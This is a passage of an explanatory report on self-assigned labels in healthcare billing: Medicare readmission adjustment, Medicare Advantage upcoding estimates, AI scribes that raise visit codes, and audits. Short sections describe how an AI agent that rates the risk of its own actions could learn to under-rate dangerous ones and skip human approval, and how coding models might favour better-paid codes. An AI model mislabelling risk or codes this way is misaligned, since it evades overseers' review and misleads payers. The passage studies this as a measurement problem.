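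An adjusted readmission rate compares the number of patients who return with the number predicted from their recorded illnesses. Suppose 20% return and the prediction is also 20%. If the hospital then records more diagnoses per patient and the prediction rises to 21%, the adjusted rate falls to about 19%, even though just as many patients return.

Adjusted readmission rates fell quickly between 2010 and 2012, and many researchers credited Medicare's readmissions programme. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, noticed that Medicare had changed its electronic claim format in the same period. The old format held nine or ten diagnoses, and the new one held 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, when most hospitals switched, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or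 more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed, so hospitals had not suddenly started finding more diagnoses in all patients, and the old format had been cutting off the lists of the sickest ones.

Ody and colleagues then recalculated the adjusted rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. By this measure, the annual decline sped up by 0.54 percentage points after the law passed, 48% less than the 1.04 points calculated with all the diagnoses. They can't be certain what hospitals would have recorded on the old form, but the first nine diagnoses are a reasonable substitute because hospitals tended to put those that most affected the risk score near the top of the list, both before and after the switch.

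Deliberate gaming would have been difficult here because the programme ignores many diagnoses recorded only during the stay being scored. A hospital would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses on earlier visits, before knowing whether that patient would be included in the scoring. A designer can apply the same approach to an AI agent by setting a case's category from evidence the agent produced before it had information about which cases would be scored.

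Estimates of how much of the improvement was due to coding vary. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues put it at 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, but they did not establish why recorded severity had risen. Comparisons with conditions and hospitals outside the programme can mislead about whether the remaining improvement was real. Ody and colleagues found that the penalised group had started with higher readmission rates, so an equal proportional fall everywhere would look largest there in percentage points. When they compared proportional changes, the penalised group had not improved detectably more than the others. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

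By contrast, MedPAC (2018) reports that raw readmission rates, which the longer form can't affect because they aren't adjusted for severity, fell faster for the conditions in the programme than for others. The higher starting rates may explain part of that too. Raw rates also depend on how hospitals classify patients, because the diagnosis determines who counts as a pneumonia case. Until October 2015, the programme left out patients whose main diagnosis was sepsis or aspiration pneumonia, so a hospital could remove a very sick pneumonia patient from its score by choosing one of those diagnoses. The study *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction* (2019) counts 2.3 million stays from 2008 to 2015 under that narrow definition and 3.6 million under the broader one Medicare has used since, which includes certain cases of sepsis and aspiration pneumonia.

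## Diagnosis coding by private Medicare insurers

A Medicare Advantage member's diagnoses determine how much the plan receives for a whole year, whereas a hospital's diagnoses determine the price of one stay. The plan can pay people to look for more diagnoses, and a diagnosis can raise the plan's income even if nobody treats the condition.

### From a diagnosis to a monthly payment

Medicare sorts diagnoses into groups called hierarchical condition categories and weights each group by how much it adds to a person's expected costs, as estimated from people in traditional Medicare. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, give the example of diabetes with acute complications, which added about $3,400 a year to a plan's payment in the period they studied. One year's diagnoses determine the next year's payment, so even a lifelong condition has to be recorded every year for the plan to keep being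 paid for it.

The hypothetical Mr. Smith, KFF's 73-year-old with diabetes and heart failure, shows the arithmetic. His plan receives $1,000 a month for an average member.

| | Without the obesity diagnosis | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra weight for having both | 0.112 | 0.112 |
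| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Risk score, after dividing by 1.067 and cutting 5.9% | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Monthly payment | $912 | $1,076 |

KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total is correct only with 0.360. The division keeps the average score at 1 from year to year, and the 5.9% cut is a flat deduction for the plans' heavier coding. The obesity diagnosis adds $164 a month, which would be the gain from mislabelling if the diagnosis were false.

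Medicare can pay a plan more than a member's care costs even when the diagnosis is true. The weight for obesity is based on the costs of patients in traditional Medicare whose doctors recorded the condition, usually because it mattered to their care. A plan that searches every member's records will probably find milder cases too, and Medicare applies the same weight to those.

### Two ways to add diagnoses without treatment

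A health risk assessment is a questionnaire about a member's health, which a doctor or nurse may go through at the member's home. The plan can report any condition that the assessment turns up, even if the member receives no care for it that year. KFF found that insurers often reward members for completing one. Geruso and Layton explain that home visits are attractive to insurers because a known chronic condition will drop out of a member's score next year if the member hasn't seen a doctor this year, and a cheap visit keeps it in. Outside contractors often make these visits, many of which appear to lead to neither follow-up care nor a message to the member's regular doctor.

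In a chart review, the insurer or its contractor goes through a doctor's notes and adds diagnoses that the doctor's office left off the claim. The doctor and the patient may never hear about the addition. A reviewer could also look for reported diagnoses that the notes don't support, but the insurer has little financial reason to pay for that unless it expects an audit. KFF found that diagnoses added through chart reviews raised the payment for one member in six.

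Some of the added diagnoses come from "unlinked" chart reviews, which aren't attached to any record of a visit. According to KFF, these supplied a third of all chart-review diagnoses in 2022. In a letter to Medicare, Fiedler (2026) estimates that they raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. Medicare will stop counting these diagnoses in 2027.

Chart reviews and risk assessments together account for about half of the plans' extra coding, according to MedPAC findings cited by Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that also helped fund KFF's brief. The other half presumably comes from ordinary visits, which an insurer can also influence, for instance by paying a doctors' group a share of the risk-adjusted payment.

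Geruso and Layton expect an insurer to pay a contractor $1.00 to find codes that bring in $1.50, whether the insurer has many competitors or none. When insurers compete, they pass some of the extra revenue to members as lower premiums or better benefits, which draws people to the plans that code most. Their model also implies that plans will spend too much on coding even when every code is accurate and members value the service, because Medicare's payment covers part of a cost that members wouldn't pay themselves.

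### Separating heavier coding from sicker members

Risk scores differ between private plans and traditional Medicare because private plans code more and because different people join them. Comparing average scores directly can therefore make it look as if private plans code less. Suppose a county has 1,000 people in traditional Medicare with an average score of 1. A hundred of the healthier ones, who average 0.8, move to private plans, where heavier coding adds 0.064 to each of their scores and brings their average to 0.864. The traditional Medicare average rises to 1.022 because healthier people left, so the private plans have the lower average despite their heavier coding.

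The county's overall average avoids this mistake. The same 1,000 people still live there, so switching systems doesn't by itself change the average. The average rises from 1 to 1.0064 only because private plans record an extra 0.064 for each of the hundred people who switched. Geruso and Layton's method relies on this. If a county's average recorded sickness rises as more of its residents join private plans, and its residents are no sicker, then the plans must be recording more for the same people.

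After 2006, a change in the law led private enrolment to grow much faster in some counties than in others. An increase of 10 percentage points in the private share raised a county's average risk score by 0.64%, which implies that plans recorded scores 6.4% higher in a member's first year than traditional Medicare would have. The difference may reach 8.7% by the second year. A 6.4% rise is equivalent to 39% of the people in a market becoming diabetic.

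The payment rules also delay the effect of a plan's coding on a new member's score. Someone who joins in January is scored that year on the previous year's diagnoses from traditional Medicare, and the plan's coding can't count until the following year. Geruso and Layton's estimate uses this delay, which makes it harder to mistake a general decline in a county's health for an effect of coding.

The study's second design followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and moved from commercial insurance to Medicare. Before 65, the gap in coding between people who would later choose private plans and those who would choose traditional Medicare was stable. The gap jumped once they entered Medicare, by an amount consistent with the county estimates. A change in a county's health couldn't explain that jump.

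The county method can still give a wrong estimate if plans expanded fastest in counties where people were getting sicker or sicker people were moving in. The Massachusetts result makes this less likely to explain the whole effect, but it covers only one state.

Doctors who treat both kinds of patient are a harder problem. If a plan's prompts lead a doctor to record more diagnoses for everyone, traditional patients also raise the county average, and the method attributes the whole increase to the plan's members. The estimate would then overstate the difference between the two systems, although the plans would still have caused the extra coding. If private plans prevent disease, the estimate could instead understate the difference, because members' better health would offset some of the added codes.

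Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate covers more than lying. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from extra diagnostic services that patients value to outright fraud, so their term is closer to what this reference calls coding intensity. A plan that charges nothing for a specialist visit may get more true diagnoses because more members go. They estimated that upcoding would cost $10.2 billion a year, or about $650 per member, if Medicare made no correction. The programme and its payment formula have changed a great deal since then, so the method is now more useful than the dollar figure.

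### When the doctors own the plan

Doctors record the diagnoses that determine a patient's risk score, but the insurer receives the money. An insurer that wants more diagnoses therefore has to persuade doctors who may gain nothing from recording them. Geruso and Layton found that plans owned by care providers had risk scores 16% higher than the same patients would have had in traditional Medicare, nearly three times the effect at plans that providers didn't own.

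*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025), which uses death rates to adjust for differences in health, also found heavier coding at provider-owned plans. It estimated that coding intensity averaged 8.4% in 2014 and ranged from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers. Coding was also heavier in plans that were large, old or highly rated for quality.

Close ties between insurers and doctors could also make records more complete, since an integrated plan can see its doctors' notes and the findings from earlier visits. Geruso and Layton point out that the same influence over doctors might help an insurer improve care. The 16% is therefore good evidence that integration makes it easier to act on the incentive, but it doesn't show how much of the extra coding was unjustified. A language model that writes both its answer and its own label is more integrated than any of these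 plans, because it can assign the label without anyone else's cooperation.

### What MedPAC estimates for 2026

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (March 2026) projects that Medicare will pay Medicare Advantage plans $615 billion in 2026. That is $76 billion, or 14%, more than Medicare would spend if the same people were in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for less than a third of the difference.

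| Source of the difference | Billions of dollars, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members who cost less than their risk scores predict | +57 |
| Heavier coding, after the 5.9% cut | +22 |
| Everything else | −3 |
| Total | +76 |

The largest item, which MedPAC calls favourable selection, arises when people who join private plans cost less to treat than others with the same diagnoses. Suppose two men have Mr. Smith's diagnoses, correctly recorded, but one of them avoids doctors. If he is more likely to join a private plan, Medicare pays an average price for someone with below-average costs. Even perfect auditing of diagnoses would not reduce this $57 billion, because it does not result from false labels.

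MedPAC projects that coding will make private plan members' risk scores about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The 5.9% cut to their scores reduces this excess to about 3.5%, which MedPAC rounds to 4%.

One of MedPAC's methods for measuring the gap, the demographic estimate (MedPAC, 2023), compares two kinds of risk score. The ordinary score uses diagnoses, and the second uses only demographic facts such as age and sex, which a plan can't influence. As an invented example, suppose private members average 1.12 on the ordinary score and 1.02 on the demographic one, while people in traditional Medicare average 1 on both. Dividing 1.12 by 1.02 gives 1.098, so the estimated difference due to coding is 9.8%.

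This approach is weak because it treats everything left over as coding. In a conference poster, MedPAC (2026) acknowledges that it does not adjust for plan members who really are in worse health than their demographics suggest. The estimate is too high if members are sicker than their demographics suggest and too low if they are healthier. Other choices of method also affect the estimates. MedPAC's estimate for 2021 rose from 10.8% to 13.2% when it revised an older approach that tracks how fast scores grow in each system.

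MedPAC's estimates have since fallen with new data. It had projected a total payment difference of 20% for 2025, and it attributes the lower figure for 2026 mainly to a new version of the payment formula, V28, and to slower recent growth in plans' risk scores. It also cut its estimate of the 2025 coding difference from 16.4% to 12.5%, according to *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, by CHIR, a health insurance research centre at Georgetown University. That cut of 3.9 percentage points is about as large as the entire excess now projected for 2026, so the 4% is a rough figure.

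The selection estimate, which accounts for most of the money, is also open to dispute. MedPAC uses people who switched out of traditional Medicare to infer what some other members would have cost there. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* reports a different figure and attributes the difference partly to this step, because people who switched may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their spending.

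Insurers vary widely around these averages. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded so lightly that the flat cut more than offset their extra coding, while eight organisations had average scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare levels. Medicare pays all of them the same amount for a given diagnosis, so the variation must come from something else, such as how hard they search for diagnoses, how much influence they have over doctors, or how sick their members are.

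### The analysis by Medicare officials

In January 2026, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published a much smaller estimate of extra coding, only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points after the V28 formula and the flat cut. According to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026), the CMS paper applied V28 to data from 2022, two years before Medicare began to phase it in. V28 drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that seemed especially easy to exploit.

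The industry used the result against MedPAC. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for the private plans, Buck (2026) compared the 1.5% to 2% with the "10% previously estimated by MedPAC" and argued that the difference raised serious questions about the commission's methods. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial called for Congress to defund MedPAC.

The comparison is misleading because the two figures describe different payment formulas. KFF's account makes it possible to line them up.

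| Estimate | Year | Payment formula | Extra coding left after the flat cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 2022 | V24 | 10% |
| CMS officials' simulation | 2022 | V28 | 1.5–2.0% |
| MedPAC's projection | 2026 | V28 | about 4% |

The first two rows differ only in the formula, and the last two differ in the year. The CMS officials also used a MedPAC-style measure of the coding difference, so their paper is hardly evidence that the measure is wrong. Arnold Ventures notes that the officials found the same gap as MedPAC for 2022 when they used the old formula. They showed that the new formula would have removed most of that gap.

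Subtracting the flat cut also makes the improvement look larger. If 10% remains after a 5.9% cut, the plans' extra coding was about 17% before it. If V28 halves that to 8.5%, which is roughly what the CMS officials found it would do, the same cut leaves about 2%. The extra coding then falls by half, while the uncorrected part falls by four fifths. Both are reasonable to report, but the first comes closer to measuring how differently the plans code, and the second measures the cost to Medicare.

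Changes in coding could explain the remaining difference between 2% and 4%. The simulation held the 2022 diagnoses fixed, as if insurers would have coded the same way under V28. Adler and colleagues think it therefore probably overstates the formula's effect in practice, since insurers can look for other diagnoses that still pay. KFF adds that coding intensity has consistently grown over time. Growth of about half a percentage point a year from 2022 to 2026 would reconcile the two numbers, and KFF considers them consistent. Michael Chernew and colleagues also considered them consistent in a reply, which Benedic Ippolito, one of the three commentators on the CMS paper, discussed in an interview with Health Affairs (2026).

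Ippolito also objected that the editorial had treated a paper about coding as if it covered the whole payment difference, when the paper left out favourable selection. But he granted that the plans save money by limiting which hospitals members can use and requiring approval for some services, and that members accept those limits in return for extra benefits. He considers it settled that Medicare spends more on people who join private plans, and thinks the real argument is over whether the extra spending is worthwhile.

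MedPAC's own figures give the plans some support. It estimates that without selection and coding, the plans would have cost $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. They will also receive an average of $2,660 per member this year to fund additional benefits and lower charges. Citing a report by the Healthcare Leadership Council, Buck complains in the memo that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024. This is a fair warning about the estimate's precision, but it doesn't show that the earlier, smaller estimate was better.

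Other official estimates of the total are lower than MedPAC's. The Congressional Budget Office projects that Medicare will pay between 5% and 10% more for people in private plans, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). The dispute continued in September, when Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event* that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, had defended the commission's work at the Better Medicare Alliance's forum.

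The disagreement about coding alone is much narrower than it appears in public debate. Under the old formula, the excess was around 10% even after the flat cut. Under the new one, it is probably between 2% and 4%, and the higher end is more plausible for 2026 because it allows four more years for insurers to adapt.

### Why totals don't identify false labels

None of these methods requires anyone to decide whether a particular diagnosis is true. That is their main advantage, since nobody could read the charts of 35 million members, but very different kinds of conduct can produce the same total. Suppose plans A and B both have scores 10% above traditional Medicare levels. Plan A found real conditions that doctors had left off their claims, while plan B invented half of its additions. Medicare overpays both by about the same amount relative to traditional Medicare, although only plan B has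 mislabelled anything. MedPAC states that the available data often can't separate complete documentation, fraud and other causes.

*Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covers 697 contracts from 193 insurers and puts the extra revenue at $33 billion in 2021. According to Becker's, in *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, the analysis distinguishes new diagnoses from those that plans keep on the record from year to year. A plan that records diabetes every year, when a doctor in traditional Medicare might skip a year, is probably right, because diabetes seldom goes away. A surplus of new diagnoses is more ambiguous. Repeated diagnoses can also be false, if the plan keeps reporting a condition after the patient has recovered.

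Retraining a model with a reward that ignores its label has the same limit. Comparing the retrained model with the original shows how much the original reward shifted the labels, but not which tasks are mislabeled.

Auditors can also use totals to decide where to look. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks insurers' contracts by coding intensity so that Medicare can focus its audits on the highest. The ranking will sometimes put a plan with unusually sick members near the top, and it will miss a plan whose false diagnoses are offset by true ones it failed to report. Someone still has to read the members' charts to find the false diagnoses, and for a diagnosis made during a home visit, the chart may contain little evidence besides the visitor's own notes.

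## AI tools that assign billing codes, and agents that rate their own risk

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to review and sign. Insurers and auditors judge a billing code mainly by that note, so the software now writes much of the evidence for the code. Some products also suggest the code. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a visit-coding tool that Oracle has put into production. The share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

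American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, depending on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. Each level earns a number of relative value units, which determine the payment. A 15-minute visit at level 3 earns 1.30 units for the doctor's work, and a 45-minute visit at level 5 earns 2.80. The level is a self-label, and billing a level 3 visit as level 5 more than doubles the payment for the doctor's work.

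### What changed when doctors got scribes

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. The study compared changes in billing among the 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with changes among other doctors over the same weeks, to remove trends that affected everyone. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Their weekly total rose by 1.81 units, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates.

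UCSF says the 0.80 extra visits are a 2.8% increase, which implies about 29 visits a week. At that volume, an extra 0.04 units per visit adds about 1.1 units a week, so more than half of the increase in weekly units may come from billing more for each visit. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the per-visit figure is 0.02 to 0.07 and the per-visit analysis left out some visits.

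Doctors at UCSF chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways that affected their billing. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) partly avoids this problem by studying 1,868 doctors in a hospital network that introduced a scribe made by Abridge in stages, without telling doctors in advance exactly when they would get access. Doctors with access had five or six more appointments a month than they otherwise would have, and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their work units rose by about 35 a month. The paper reports this as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of that number.

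The extra visits and higher levels also don't account for all 35 units. Six extra visits at 2.80 units each would add 16.8, and raising three others from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5. The remaining 14 or so units may come from procedures or other better-paid services, or from error in the estimates.

Vendors report revenue gains several times larger than those found in studies with comparison groups. A study of 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes, found a gain of $167.37 per clinician a month, according to HIT Consultant (2026). *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a health system that gained $1,004 per provider a month, but that figure comes from a validation study of a vendor's product.

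| Evidence | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Study of 8,581 clinicians | about $2,000 |
| UCSF study | about $3,000 |
| Validation study of a vendor's product | about $12,000 |
| Another vendor's advertised gain | $13,000 |

The figures cover different services and payers, so part of the gap may be real. Vendors also have a reason to publicise their most successful customers.

Evidence on diagnoses per visit is weaker. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) reports that documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 in a study at Texas Oncology. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count towards risk scores rose by 14% per visit, according to Abridge, its scribe vendor. The paper describes no comparison group for either figure.

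A longer series shows why comparison groups matter. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* follows six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But scribes spread mainly towards the end of that period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021. Nationally, Trilliant Health had earlier found that level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of physician office visits between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems might therefore have happened without scribes.

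### Three explanations for higher codes

A scribe could raise billing in three ways:

- Fuller documentation: the note records real complexity that a busy doctor would have left out.
- Configuration: people set up the software to look for details and codes that bring in more money.
- Model bias: the model itself favours codes that pay more, perhaps because of patterns in its training data, even when nobody has asked it to.

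The comparisons at UCSF and in the Abridge network are reasonable evidence that scribes raise billing, but they can't show whether the extra units reflect more services, accurate coding or upcoding. Holmgren and colleagues call for research into this question.

Fuller documentation is plausible because, as Dai and colleagues note, doctors often omit longstanding conditions or understate how complex a decision was. In *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, Wong (2026) summarises a study in which notes grew longer while doctors spent slightly less time writing them. But the added text could include padding as well as facts that doctors would previously have left out.

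Aslim and colleagues go further and conclude that the higher levels reflect care that doctors actually delivered. They did not test this, because they did not compare the notes with what happened in the visits. They also found that doctors left 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unchanged and accepted more of it as they gained experience. Doctors may have learned that the notes were good, or begun to check them less carefully.

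At UCSF, insurers didn't reject a larger share of adopters' claims, which the university takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. This is weak evidence that the codes were accurate, because checking a code against the note, like re-coding a hospital chart, misses any exaggeration in the note.

The evidence on how hospitals configure AI scribes comes mainly from marketing. Dai and colleagues quote a funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare says its scribe platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Such claims show what customers want to buy, but not how hospitals set up the software. The evidence on AI tools for insurers' chart reviews is similarly limited. Georgetown CHIR reports that companies have begun selling tools designed for Medicare's new V28 payment formula, but does not estimate how many diagnoses the tools add or how many of those are false.

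Researchers could test for configuration and model bias by giving a model the same patient record several times and changing only what the instructions say about payment. If the codes rise with the payment, the model is responding to the incentive in its instructions. If the instructions don't mention payment and the model still overstates codes more often than it understates them, judged against expert coders, the model itself is biased. None of the studies above did this.

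Overall accuracy can't substitute for such a test. GAO cites a developer that reports more than 95% accuracy for its coding software. If all the errors raised the payment, the software could still add a lot to a hospital's income. GAO also found few independent studies of accuracy.

Reviewers could compare a note with a recording of the conversation to help determine whether the note is true, but the recording wouldn't show why a false statement got into it. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for 30 days, and GAO says some tools may not store them at all. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes and health spending.

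### A diagnosis that rose without its treatment

Insurers' best evidence that coded diagnoses have increased more than treatment comes from hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans from April 2022 to March 2025. They examined anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth, a diagnosis that can move a stay into a better-paid payment group, and blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

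| Share of maternity stays | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals where the code grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The anaemia code tripled at the high-growth hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. This alone doesn't prove the codes were false, because hospitals might have started to record mild cases that don't need a transfusion. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. This is direct evidence of false or unsupported labels, but it comes from a single outlier, and the auditor had a financial interest in the result.

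None of this shows that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues point out that it coincided with the spread of AI documentation and coding tools, but they grouped hospitals by growth in the code, not by whether they used AI. This grouping also guarantees that growth differs between the groups. Some of the growth could be catching up, since the high-growth hospitals started at about half the others' rate, but they finished well above it. Human coders produced similar patterns long before language models existed.

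The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes rising severity to older and sicker patients, simpler care moving out of hospitals, and changes in coding rules. These factors could explain a gradual national rise, but they explain less convincingly why one diagnosis tripled at some hospitals while barely changing at others.

### Could similar models inflate bills together?

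If many hospitals use similar models, those models may make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical billing in an appendix, which makes a conceptual argument and contains no billing data.

Suppose N providers each make billing errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two providers' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

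(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

Adding providers reduces only the independent part of their average error. If 100 providers' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10%, their average error has a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, that standard deviation is about 5.5%, and adding thousands more providers would hardly reduce it.

Ross and colleagues argue that providers' models could learn the same links between diagnoses and payment and inflate bills together as a result. Insurers' models, trained on the resulting claims, could learn to deny more of them. Each side's behaviour would then change what the other learns from. More capable models might make this worse because they would be better at finding ambiguities in the billing rules.

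The formula supports only part of this argument. It assumes that errors average zero, so it describes swings in the general level of billing, not a steady rise. If every model overstated bills by 3%, total billing would be 3% too high whether or not the other errors were correlated. Inflation requires errors that overstate bills on average, and the missing payment experiments would measure whether they do.

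Ross and colleagues had seven language models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios in simulated financial markets. More capable pairs of models behaved more similarly once the researchers had removed the models' response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If billing works the same way, buying from different vendors might not help much, but the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

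The argument does weaken one of Trilliant Health's defences of scribes, that fraud across unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. Shared software could produce the same false codes at many hospitals without anyone coordinating or intending it.

Insurers have begun to respond by cutting payments. Dai and colleagues report that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The American Hospital Association complains that some insurers lower payments without reading the records. PHTI warns that such cuts may hurt small and rural practices that never used AI. These policies show that insurers and providers are adapting to each other, but not that their models share errors.

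### Agents that rate the risk of their own actions

Software agents can also rate the risk of their own actions. In OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, the language model can attach a risk level to an action it proposes, such as running a command. That level determines whether the agent pauses to ask a person for approval, so a dangerous action may run without review if the model rates it as low risk.

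In ordinary use, the rating doesn't feed into a reward, so the model can't raise its score by mislabelling risk. Training could change that if a developer rewarded finished tasks and requests for approval sometimes delayed or stopped the work. Rollouts with lower ratings would need fewer approvals and finish more often, so the optimiser would reinforce those ratings.

There is little evidence on how accurate these ratings are. A single accuracy figure would mislead, because dangerous actions are usually rare. If 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a model that rates every action as low risk is right 98% of the time and misses all 20. A useful test would report the share of dangerous actions that the model rates too low and the share of harmless actions that interrupt the user.

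The closest evidence is the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which models often treated impossible tasks as feasible although they gained nothing by it. Judging feasibility is different from judging danger, so those error rates don't apply to risk ratings. But they suggest that developers should measure a model's errors before using its own risk ratings to decide when to consult a person.

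## What audits of self-chosen labels have achieved

Medicare's audits of private plans find many unsupported diagnoses but, for most of their history, have recovered very little money. Insurers deciding how hard to search for diagnoses have therefore had little reason to worry about the audits.

### How an audit of a private plan works

The main audit programme is Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). CMS selects a contract, under which an insurer runs one or more plans, and samples the contract's members for one payment year. The insurer sends medical records for the diagnoses that raised its payments for those members, and coders check whether a record supports each diagnosis. CMS (2023) calls these audits its main corrective action for unsupported diagnoses.

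The insurer chooses which records to send, and one valid record is enough to support a condition. CMS has therefore decided to accept no more than two per condition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes*. The law firm adds that CMS plans to buy AI software to help its coders, but that certified human coders will make any decision that could lead to a refund.

A diagnosis can be unsupported but true if the doctor documented the condition badly, or supported but false if the record is wrong.

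After checking a sample, CMS can either recover only the overpayments it found or extrapolate. To extrapolate, it adds up the discrepancies in the sample, calculates an error rate and applies that rate to the whole contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology*.

### Why refunds of sampled errors barely change the incentive

Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, and the insurer has reported a false diagnosis worth $2,000 a year for 10% of them. The insurer gains $10 million. If CMS samples 200 members and catches all 20 false diagnoses among them, the insurer refunds $40,000 and keeps 99.6% of the gain.

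Extrapolating the 10% error rate would recover the full $10 million. Auditors usually ask for less, in case the sample happened to contain unusually many errors. Here, the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is an error rate of about 6.5%, which gives a refund of about $6.5 million.

The insurer also has to consider how likely an audit is. In May 2025, CMS said it had been auditing about 60 contracts a year and would now audit all eligible contracts, about 550. The table gives the average refund the insurer should expect for its $10 million gain.

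| What CMS recovers | 60 of 550 contracts audited | Every contract audited |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled errors only | $4,400 | $40,000 |
| Extrapolated, lower end of the interval | $710,000 | $6.5 million |
| Extrapolated in full | $1.1 million | $10 million |

Only the last figure matches the gain, and even there the insurer breaks even, because a refund returns the gain without adding a fine. With 60 of 550 contracts audited and full extrapolation, the audit condition would require a fine of about eight times the gain on top of the refund.

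One real audit used both methods on the same contract. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits plans separately from CMS, examined a Humana contract for 2017 and 2018. Its *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes That Humana Health Plan* recommends a refund of $274,151 for 2017, which covers only the sampled errors, and $6,503,234 for 2018, which the office extrapolated. *OIG audit*, from RISE, an association for health plan staff, puts the estimated overpayment for the two years combined at $13.1 million. The overpayments in the two years were therefore probably similar, and the difference in refunds came almost entirely from the method.

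An earlier audit of HumanaChoice, another Humana plan, covered 2015 and 2016. HHS OIG found $480,295 of net overpayments in the sample and estimated at least $27.3 million overall. The office asked for only the $480,295, less than 2% of its estimate, because CMS limits extrapolation, Becker's reported.

### Refunds that arrive a decade late

The audit notices on the website of CMS (2026) show how far behind the programme has been.

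| Payment year | Step | Date of CMS's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Method for reports recently issued to 30 contracts | January 2025 |
| 2012 and 2013 | Method for calculating the refunds | May 2025 |
| 2014 and 2015 | Audit results | March 2026 |
| 2020 | Start of the audits | March 2026 |
| 2021 | Start of the audits | May 2026 |

A delay this long is worth money to the insurer. If it can earn 5% a year and owes no interest on the refund, repaying a dollar after 13 years is equivalent to repaying about 53 cents immediately. An insurer that eventually returned every false payment for 2011 would still have kept nearly half their value.

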